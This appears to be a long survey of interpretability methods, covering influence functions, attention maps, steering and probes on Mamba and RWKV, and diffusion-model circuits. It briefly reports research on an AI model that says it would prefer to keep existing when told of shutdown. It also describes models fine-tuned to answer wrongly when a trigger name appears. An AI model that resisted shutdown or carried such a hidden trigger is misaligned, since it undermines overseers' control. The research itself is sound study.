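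The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a median of 3. Replacing the 10 with 100 raises the mean to 22 but leaves the median at 3. A single observation can have unlimited influence on the mean but not on the median, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

### From the mean to a trained model

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning, to find the training examples most responsible for a particular prediction. Their derivation follows the same steps as the one for the mean:

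1. Give a training example z a small extra weight ε. The parameters then settle at a slightly different minimum, at a distance δ from the old one.
2. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. After the move it is about H·δ, where H is the Hessian. The extra weight contributes ε·g_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. The two must cancel at the new minimum, so δ = −ε·H⁻¹·g_z.
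3. The loss on a test example changes by about g_test·δ, where g_test is the gradient of that loss.
4. Removing z from a training set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Together these give

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n)·g_test·H⁻¹·g_z

In the sample above, the model is one number, θ = 4, and the loss on an observation x is ½(x − θ)². The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. For a test observation of 1 the gradient is 3, so the formula gives (1/5) × 3 × (−6) = −3.6 as the estimated change in test loss when the 10 is removed. The actual change is −3.375, from 4.5 to 1.125. The negative sign means that the 10 made this prediction worse.

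An example that the model fits perfectly has zero gradient and therefore no influence, so removing any one of the three rides in the taxi model leaves w at 2. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. In the network with curvatures of 3.9 and 0.1, a training gradient along the flat direction has 39 times the effect of an equally long one along the steep direction.

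Koh and Liang used a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the inverse Hessian matters. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, simply because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful because they were very different from the test image by the model's measure.

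The derivation rests on three main assumptions:

- the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian;
- training has reached that minimum;
- a weight of 1/n is small enough for the straight-line approximation.

A regularised logistic regression satisfies all three. Neural networks violate the first, and most also violate the second because developers usually stop training early.

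To avoid inverting the Hessian, Koh and Liang compute s = H⁻¹·g_test with repeated Hessian–vector products. One such s serves for every training example, since all that remains is to multiply it by each training gradient. One of their two procedures, later known as LiSSA, repeats the update

s_new = g_test + s_old − H·s_old

With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, successive values of s are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the gradient divided by the curvature, 1/0.5 = 2. Each step can estimate the curvature H from one randomly chosen training example. On a training set of 55,000 images, 50,000 of these steps were enough for accurate results.

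### The dispute over neural networks

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression that classified the ten handwritten digits. They took a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They also applied the method to a small convolutional network, where the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, for example, an eigenvalue of −0.05 becomes 0.05. If λ is large enough to make every eigenvalue positive, the matrix can be inverted safely.

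Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, pointed out that this convolutional network had only 2,600 parameters and was one of the few deep networks on which anyone had shown the method to work. They began with the Iris dataset (four measurements on each of 150 flowers from three species) and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They then measured the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining.

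| Network on Iris | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 5 units, with weight decay | 0.97 |
| The same network without weight decay | 0.51 |
| Width 8 | 0.82 |
| Width 50 | 0.56 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights, which adds curvature in every direction and brings the loss closer to convex. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping before they could invert it. Correlations between influence estimates and retraining results also fell considerably when they increased the depth to eight layers, and the largest curvature rose with depth. The results depended on which test example they chose. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, even the retraining results were noisy, so a low correlation there could reflect that noise.

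In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network design and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the difference from the earlier study to its lack of statistical tests. On larger networks and datasets, however, their correlations also fell sharply. They blamed the retraining check, because the test loss of a small network trained on digits jumped during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its old minimum. They also showed that both a close match and a visibly poor one could have a rank correlation of 0.85.

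Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the formula disagrees with retraining and divided the disagreement into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, because retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that continues from the trained weights;
- the proximity gap, because damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights;
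- the non-convergence gap, because a network that stopped early will change with further training even if nobody removes an example;
- the linearisation error, from using a straight line in place of a curve;
- the solver error, from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The warm-start gap arises even in a model that predicts w₁ + w₂ and has a single target of 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5), and both solutions fit the target exactly.

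Across models from small classifiers to a two-layer transformer, most of the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining came from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. In most of the networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore regard the gaps as a difference in what the two methods measure. Leave-one-out retraining measures what a new training run would produce, while influence functions estimate a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function.

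### The proximal Bregman response function

To compute this function, start from the trained network, finished or not, and look for new weights that balance three aims: keep the predictions on the training data as they are, make the loss on the removed example worse, and stay close to the current weights. In symbols, the new weights minimise

average change in predictions − (1/n)·(loss on the removed example) + (λ/2)·(distance from the current weights)²

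"Bregman" refers to the way of measuring the change in predictions. For common losses, minimizing this change amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the true labels. "Proximal" refers to the penalty on distance.

The sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 shows why this differs from retraining. Suppose training stopped early, with the estimate at 3 instead of 4. Full retraining without the 10 gives 2.5, a change of −0.5, which combines the effect of removing the 10 (−1.5) with the effect of finishing the training (+1). The response function, with λ set to zero, compares against the unfinished estimate of 3 and gives 1.25, a change of −1.75. The influence formula gives a change of −(10 − 3)/5 = −1.4, which roughly approximates the response function, as expected with five observations, but is far from the −0.5 given by retraining.

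Bae and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. They deleted random training images one at a time and correlated the influence estimates with three measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
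| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The figures are rank correlations, and every network except the first is convolutional. The high values in the last column are less surprising than they look, because Bae and colleagues built the response function by working backwards from what the formula approximates. The values show that the numerical shortcuts are accurate, but whether the response function is the quantity a researcher wants depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that it serves well for finding mislabelled or influential examples, which does not require an exact forecast of retraining. Their explanation does not cover the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found on Iris, because those networks were retrained from the trained weights and the warm-start gap cannot account for the result.

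Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, reached a related conclusion by studying the course of training. They proved that convexity matters less than people had assumed. If the Hessian is invertible, the altered loss has a stationary point near the trained weights, and the formula locates it. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point, and two training runs that differ only in the weight of a few examples drift apart. Their upper bound on the distance between the runs grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. For example, if a small difference grows by 1% per step, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

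In their experiments the distance did grow exponentially. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training with the data in the same order, and compared the losses on 16 test examples with the influence estimates after each step. For BERT, trained to classify sentence sentiment, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped quickly to around zero. For an image classifier, the correlation was never as high and also declined steadily.

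Schioppa and colleagues treat an influence score as a forecast of what a short period of fine-tuning would do. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels, and trained the model on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but with an image classifier it raised the success rate by only 2%.

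Under both accounts, the score applies only near the trained weights. A developer therefore needs further evidence before using it to decide which documents to leave out when training the next model from scratch.

### Reaching 52 billion parameters

By 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image transformer with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, needed a new way to approximate the curvature and a way to handle the training gradients with less computation.

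Grosse and colleagues represented the curvature with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as locally linear in the weights and so has no negative eigenvalues. LiSSA needs a separate run of perhaps thousands of steps for every prediction studied, so they replaced it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which they fit once per model.

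EK-FAC builds on an older approximation, K-FAC. The gradient for one weight in a layer is the weight's input activation times the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes these two quantities vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its full block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. The two small matrices have a million entries each, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximate block.

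The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the layer's complete gradients, which adds another million numbers. It matters in a transformer because the same weights act on every token, and different tokens' contributions to the gradient are correlated. Researchers had devised K-FAC for plain layered networks, then made separate assumptions for convolutional and recurrent ones. Grosse and colleagues doubted that those assumptions held for transformers, so they measured the curvature instead of relying on them.

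The method also ignores interactions between layers, a shortcut that Granziol and Juarev later found unreliable when all layers change at once. Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to the MLP layers and treated the attention weights as fixed.

The training gradients posed a different problem, because searching a whole training corpus for one prediction requires computing the gradient for every sequence in it, which takes as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues first tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query (the prompt and response under study). But this would miss any influence from sequences that share an idea with the query but not its vocabulary.

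The second remedy, query batching, works because training gradients do not depend on the query. Grosse and colleagues computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries. This required holding all the query gradients in memory, so they compressed each query's gradient matrices to rank 32, which reduces a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix from a million numbers to 64,000. The influence scores barely changed, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

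Grosse et al. (2023) validated their influence estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA did, with a small fraction of the computation when there were several queries. Both matched it better than a simple product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature. They did not compare the estimates with retraining, which would have required too much computation.

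### Shared words and shared themes

One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant, told that it was about to be shut down, replied that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about a coalition government in Israel. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a departing crew, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

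Other queries gave similar results. In one, an assistant rejected a proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". The most influential sequence for the smallest model was a comment on parody containing the same phrase, while for the largest model it was a discussion of how to design a cleaning robot's objectives so that it does no damage.

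Influence was spread over many training sequences, so the models had evidently not copied their answers from a few documents. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by e, or about 2.7. For the eight queries plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence.

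Grosse and colleagues also found that this generalisation was limited by the order of phrases. A training sequence had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. The influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed.

The evidence for shared themes comes mostly from reading the top sequences and judging whether they look relevant. The analysis covered only pretrained models, although many queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant. It shows which texts made a response more likely before fine-tuning, but not why the final assistant preferred it.

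### A controlled test

To judge objectively whether influence functions find the relevant training examples, researchers have to know in advance which examples taught the model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for grammatical rules and facts. For each property, they trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed the property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the full model must have learned those from the removed sentences. They then computed influence scores in the full model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

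One of the grammatical properties was the use of negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). The model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs when trained on the full corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, and in 54%, close to guessing, when trained without the relevant sentences.

The influence scores in the table are from the best of three versions of the method. To focus on the property, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They ran the same comparison with BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no model.

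| Property | Example | Top ten sentences with the property | Compared with keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | better |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | better |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | much worse (keyword search: 100%) |
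| Facts, general corpus | the capital of a country | 35% | better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the capital of a country | 26% | better |

Keyword search has an advantage with reflexives because "himself" and "herself" are the only difference between the correct and incorrect sentences. Its weakness on facts is partly due to the ranking, which subtracts one sentence from the other. If the two differ only in the name of a country, this leaves a search for the country's name. Keyword search did substantially better on facts when ranked by the correct sentence alone. Earlier work, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, had also found keyword search better at retrieving sentences that state a fact.

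Highly ranked sentences that lacked a grammatical property may still have been relevant, and most had some part of it. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may well have helped. The results for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect a side effect of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

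Of the three versions, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar, which uses a different estimate of curvature, was slightly better than K-FAC on facts, and a simple gradient comparison was consistently the worst. Using curvature still improves the results, as it did for Koh and Liang's logistic regression.

The models were small, all of one architecture, and each came from a single training run. Facts were also a less clean test than grammar. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts from the general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia. Outside an experiment, nobody can supply an incorrect counterpart for each sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for facts, "there" sentences and question word order, but not for polarity items and reflexives.

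### Influence without the inverse Hessian

If a network has many equally good settings of its weights, its Hessian has eigenvalues of zero and no inverse. Damping makes the matrix invertible but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Retraining is also partly random, so a comparison with one retrained model can mislead. In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed predicting how removing data changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

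Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a distribution of this kind. They let the weights wander randomly around their trained values, favouring settings with low training loss, and record the losses on the training example and on the query at each point. The influence is

influence = −covariance(loss on the training example, loss on the query)

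If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight will also lower the loss on the query.

This definition doesn't use a Hessian, but a one-parameter example shows how it is connected to the classical formula. Near a minimum where the summed training loss has curvature h, the weight varies with a variance of 1/h, so it moves further where the loss is flat. If the two losses have gradients of 2 and 3 there, and h is 4, their covariance is approximately 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. This is g_test·H⁻¹·g_z for a single parameter. Kreer and colleagues prove that the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one whenever the Hessian can be inverted. By the standard set earlier, the Bayesian version is a new measurement that agrees with the classical one where the classical one is valid.

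One method estimates influence by varying the model's weights. It takes ordinary training steps, adds random noise to each, and pulls the weights gently back towards their starting point. At each sampled set of weights, it only has to run the model forward on the examples. It works on any model that can be trained with gradients, whereas EK-FAC covers only certain types of layer. It also gives an influence score for every pair of tokens. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, it strongly linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

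Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. The Bayesian scores did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. They did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with 14 million parameters, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights properly.

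Which method is faster also depends on scale. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, which has 2 million parameters. On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. EK-FAC would catch up with more queries, because it can reuse the same fit for all of them. Kreer and colleagues measured only computational requirements at that size, since retraining was infeasible, so it is unknown whether the faster scores are also accurate. The results also depend on how strongly the weights are pulled back and how much noise they receive, and there is no settled way to choose either.

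### When the model generates its own training data

All these versions assume a training set that is fixed before training starts, so removing one example leaves the others unchanged. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed dataset, because the model produces its own training data by trying things out, and each update changes what it tries next. Suppose a simulated robot happens to take a good step early in training. The update makes similar steps more likely, so the robot's later data contains more of them. Without that first step, much of the later data would never have existed.

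Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, redefined leave-one-out for this setting. They remove one use of one sample from a single update, then replay the rest of the training, including the collection of new data by the altered model. The removal can affect the result by two routes. It shifts the weights, and later updates carry that shift forward (the optimisation effect). It also changes the data that the model collects afterwards (the sampling effect). Their approximation follows the shift from one update to the next:

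new shift = A·(previous shift) + B·(shift at the start of the round)

A describes how an ordinary update changes a small difference in the weights, and it contains the Hessian. B describes how a difference in the weights changes a round's data. B is absent in the round where the removal happens, because the model has already collected that round's data.

Earlier methods for reinforcement learning measured a sample's effect only within a single training round. In a spacecraft-landing game, Liu and colleagues found samples that seemed harmful within one round but helped in the long run, including one in which the lander steadied itself. The single-round scores also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

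They then tested their estimates on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed groups of samples, retrained with newly collected data, and correlated the predicted effects with the actual ones. The table includes TracIn, which uses products of gradients and leaves out both effects.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
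| Optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling effect, which had seemed to be the fundamental obstacle, added almost nothing. But this test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, so the changed data had little time to have consequences. Liu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the sampling effect that grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The bound requires small updates and a learning rate that falls from round to round, so it does not settle what happens in long runs at a constant rate.

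Even the best correlations are only about 0.2, so the scores are a poor guide to the effect of any particular sample, but they can still be useful when applied to many samples. Liu and colleagues used the optimisation effect to filter out harmful samples during training. This led to faster learning and better final performance than no filter or a single-round filter, on standard control tasks and in an experiment that trained a language model to write less toxic text.

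## Methods tied to one architecture, and trials on newer ones

Every neural network has activations and a loss, but only some have gates, a particular final layer or attention weights. Three well-known methods each read one of those parts directly, so researchers could use each method on a new architecture only if it had the same part or somebody found a substitute.

### Gates and cells in recurrent networks

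Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the source code of the Linux kernel. At each character, an LSTM updates every memory cell by

new value = f × old value + i × candidate value

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each time step. A forget gate near 1 preserves the memory, and one near 0 erases it.

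Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by the value of a single cell and looked for patterns. One cell's value started high at each new line and fell until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. Training carried error signals back over only 100 characters, yet one cell tracked a quotation for about 230.

They also measured how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so their cells held information for a long time. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, which would have meant that its cell ignored the past. These thresholds are coarse, because a forget gate fixed at 0.9 leaves about a third of a value after ten characters and almost nothing after 100. To keep half of a value for 230 characters, the gate would have to average 0.997.

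Even within the recurrent family, the reading needed translation. A GRU has no forget gate, and its update gate z does both jobs:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

Hupkes and colleagues applied the statistics to the update gates of their arithmetic network, where a gate near 0 preserves the memory. They found cells that acted as memory much of the time, but they considered such results hard to interpret and relied mainly on probes.

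An ordinary transformer has no forget gates, so the gate statistics can't be computed for it. Colouring text by a unit's activation works on any network that reads text, and Barez and colleagues count this method among the forerunners of current research on transformers. Gate statistics might still be useful on Mamba, which multiplies its old state by a factor between 0 and 1 at each token, much as an LSTM does with its forget gate f.

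### Class activation maps

A class activation map shows which regions of a picture led an image classifier to its answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, obtained such maps from convolutional networks with an unusually simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network adds up each feature map over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the totals:

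class score = Σ_k w_k × (total of feature map k)

Because both steps are sums, their order does not matter. Applying the weights before adding up the positions gives each position's contribution to the score:

contribution of a position = Σ_k w_k × (value of feature map k at that position)

Suppose there are two feature maps on a grid of four positions, with values (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), and the weights for "dog" are 2 and 0.5. The maps sum to 4 and 2, so the score for "dog" is 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 9. The four positions contribute 6, 2, 0 and 1, which also add up to 9, and the first position is the most important.

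Zhou and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Their best network, trained without boxes, had an error of 37.1% on this task, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, which was trained with them.

Popular networks of the time, such as AlexNet and VGG, instead passed the last feature maps through several fully connected layers, which mix all the positions together. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer and the pooling step, and trained the networks further on 1.3 million photographs. Classification error usually rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, but AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two more convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. The maps also describe the rebuilt network, which may not use the same image regions as the original.

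*Grad-CAM* (2016) removed the need to rebuild the network by replacing the weights w_k with gradients. For each feature map, it averages over all positions the rate at which the class score changes with the map's values. In the network that Zhou and colleagues used, that rate is proportional to w_k at every position, so the two methods produce the same map up to scale, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM also works on networks with fully connected layers and on those that write captions or answer questions about pictures. In human studies, its maps helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks that had made the same predictions. Grad-CAM extended the method to many more convolutional networks, but it still needs feature maps laid out on a grid.

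### The dispute over attention weights

Translation systems built on recurrent networks used attention from 2014, before the transformer was introduced. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, which makes them easy to display as shading over the words of a sentence. Many researchers took the darkest words as the reason for the model's prediction.

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it was a mistake to treat attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. They tested recurrent models with an attention layer and, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts, found that words with high attention weights were not necessarily the ones that gradients identified as important. They also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and often found them. This can happen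 when two words carry the same information. If both words have the value 5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a result of 5, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objecting that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and altered each weight as if it were independent. In a real model, one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every sentence. The alternative weights also performed less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). Wiegreffe and Pinter added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Their reply shows that learned weights are not arbitrary, but not that the words with the highest weights caused the prediction.

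Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights show which words matter by removing words in order of supposed importance and observing how soon the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that ranking words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other repairs, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of the vectors being mixed, since a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2. Bastings and Filippova questioned the need to repair attention weights when gradient-based measures already exist.

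Researchers still plot attention, but more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates why language models sometimes use a word their instructions forbid. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, the average attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it, so the attention weights could not distinguish failure from success. The paper cautions that attention weights show how a model routes information, not whether it uses that information.

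### Deriving attention weights for Mamba

Mamba has no attention layer to display, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that its central layer can be rewritten as one. For each input channel, the layer updates its state and output by

state_i = A_i × state_(i−1) + B_i × input_i

output_i = C_i × state_i

A, B and C depend on the input. Substituting each state into the next expresses every output as a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight of token j in the output at token i is

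weight = C_i × (A_(j+1) × … × A_i) × B_j

Suppose the state is a single number and C is always 1. B is 1 at token 1, 0.2 at token 2 and 1 at token 3, while A is 0.5 at token 2 and 0.9 at token 3. In the output at token 3, token 1 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, token 2 has 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and token 3 has 1.

These weights can be negative and do not add up to 1, and there are far more of them. A small image transformer has 3 attention heads per layer, while the comparable Mamba model has 384 channels, each of which produces several matrices that the layer adds together. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels before displaying anything. The formula also leaves out the convolution and the gate that surround this layer in a Mamba block, so their most detailed method uses gradients of the whole block's output.

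Researchers compared heatmaps from a Mamba image classifier and a transformer with the true outlines of objects in photographs. They measured the percentage of pixels that each heatmap correctly assigned to object or background.

| How the heatmap combines the weights | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | 59.7% | 67.6% |
| Product of the layers' matrices | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| Weights combined with gradients | 79.3% | 74.7% |

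Ali and colleagues also blacked out parts of each picture, starting with those the heatmap marked as most relevant. Mamba's accuracy fell faster than the transformer's for two of the three methods, a sign of a good heatmap. But it also fell faster when they started with the least relevant parts, and they suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to missing patches. They warn against using these scores to decide which model is easier to explain. The tests show that heatmaps from the derived weights carry useful information about the picture, though Jain and Wallace's objection still applies to any single weight.

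### Steering, lenses and probes on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues tried to reproduce three findings from transformers on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model that can train in parallel.

Paulo and colleagues found that adding a "steering vector" to a model's activations changes its behaviour. They tested seven behaviours on two recurrent models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, and on transformers of similar size. The steering vector is the average activation when the model gives answers that show a behaviour, such as flattering the user, minus the average when it gives the opposite answers. The experimenter multiplies the vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and adds it to one layer's activations.

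Steering worked on both recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, without any change to the procedure, and had the largest effect in the middle layers. Among the smaller models, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. It had little effect on flattery or on refusing requests. Its effect on RWKV was smaller than on the larger transformer, Llama 2, but more consistent.

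Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because these models compress the whole text into a state. They therefore computed a second steering vector from the state. Adding this vector also changed the model's behaviour, but using both vectors together had only slightly more effect than using one, perhaps because a change to the activations already alters the state. With state steering, a single change just before the reply was enough to make RWKV tell a story about dogs in French, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector at every token.

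Paulo and colleagues also tested the tuned lens on newer architectures. Its predecessor, the logit lens, applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction. The tuned lens first passes the layer's activation through a small correction trained for that layer. As in transformers, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, both lenses returned the current token instead of predicting the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, and Paulo and colleagues think this explains both that result and why Mamba's lens predictions were worse than those of other models at the same relative depth.

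For the third finding, they fine-tuned Mamba and a matching transformer to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe based on the difference between average activations averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, and a logistic regression probe averaged 0.76 and 0.69. Scores varied widely across the 11 tasks. On Mamba, the probes scored 0.97 or more for the sentiment of a text but only about 0.5, no better than guessing, for squaring numbers. A separate detector meant to flag the Bob cases did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

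All three findings therefore broadly carried over, with little adaptation of the methods. But each method reads or shifts activations without identifying which components produce them. Circuit analysis does identify those components, but Paulo and colleagues did not try it. Barez and colleagues note that others have since adapted it to state-space models, with varying success.

### Induction and conversion in diffusion models

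The two-way copying circuit that Catruna and Radoi found in small diffusion models starts its search differently from the autoregressive one. An autoregressive model can start from the current token. In a diffusion model, every masked position starts with the same mask vector, so an earlier layer must first write the neighbouring tokens into that position to give the model something to search for.

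Looking both ways did not make the copying mechanism itself stronger. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.39 on the copying test when they could see tokens on both sides of the mask, but 2.23 when the only nearby tokens they could see were to its left. Matched autoregressive models scored 3.46.

Probing and patching showed that the models track what fraction of the whole text is masked, a property with no counterpart in an autoregressive model. After the first layer, a linear probe at a single position could predict this fraction with an R² of 0.82 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction. To check that the models use this information, Catruna and Radoi copied the corresponding direction from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one. This made the models' predictions less certain, by 13% to 88% of the difference in certainty between the two runs, depending on the model. Neither method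 needed changes, but the researchers had to think of a new property to test.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied larger models that developers had converted from autoregressive to masked diffusion by further training. Dream was converted from Qwen2.5 and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2, and all four have 7 billion parameters. Kong and colleagues used a refined form of attribution patching to rank the connections between components, and kept the top 1,000 in each model. To make the comparison fair, they gave the two inputs in each diffusion test identical masks, so the inputs differed only in the visible text.

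They measured the overlap as the number of connections two models share divided by the number that appear in either. With 1,000 connections per model, an overlap of 0.193 means about 320 shared connections, and 0.008 means about 16. They also calculated the average layer of the important components before and after conversion.

| Task | Dream: overlap | Dream: average layer | DiffuLLaMA: overlap | DiffuLLaMA: average layer |
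|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right name | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

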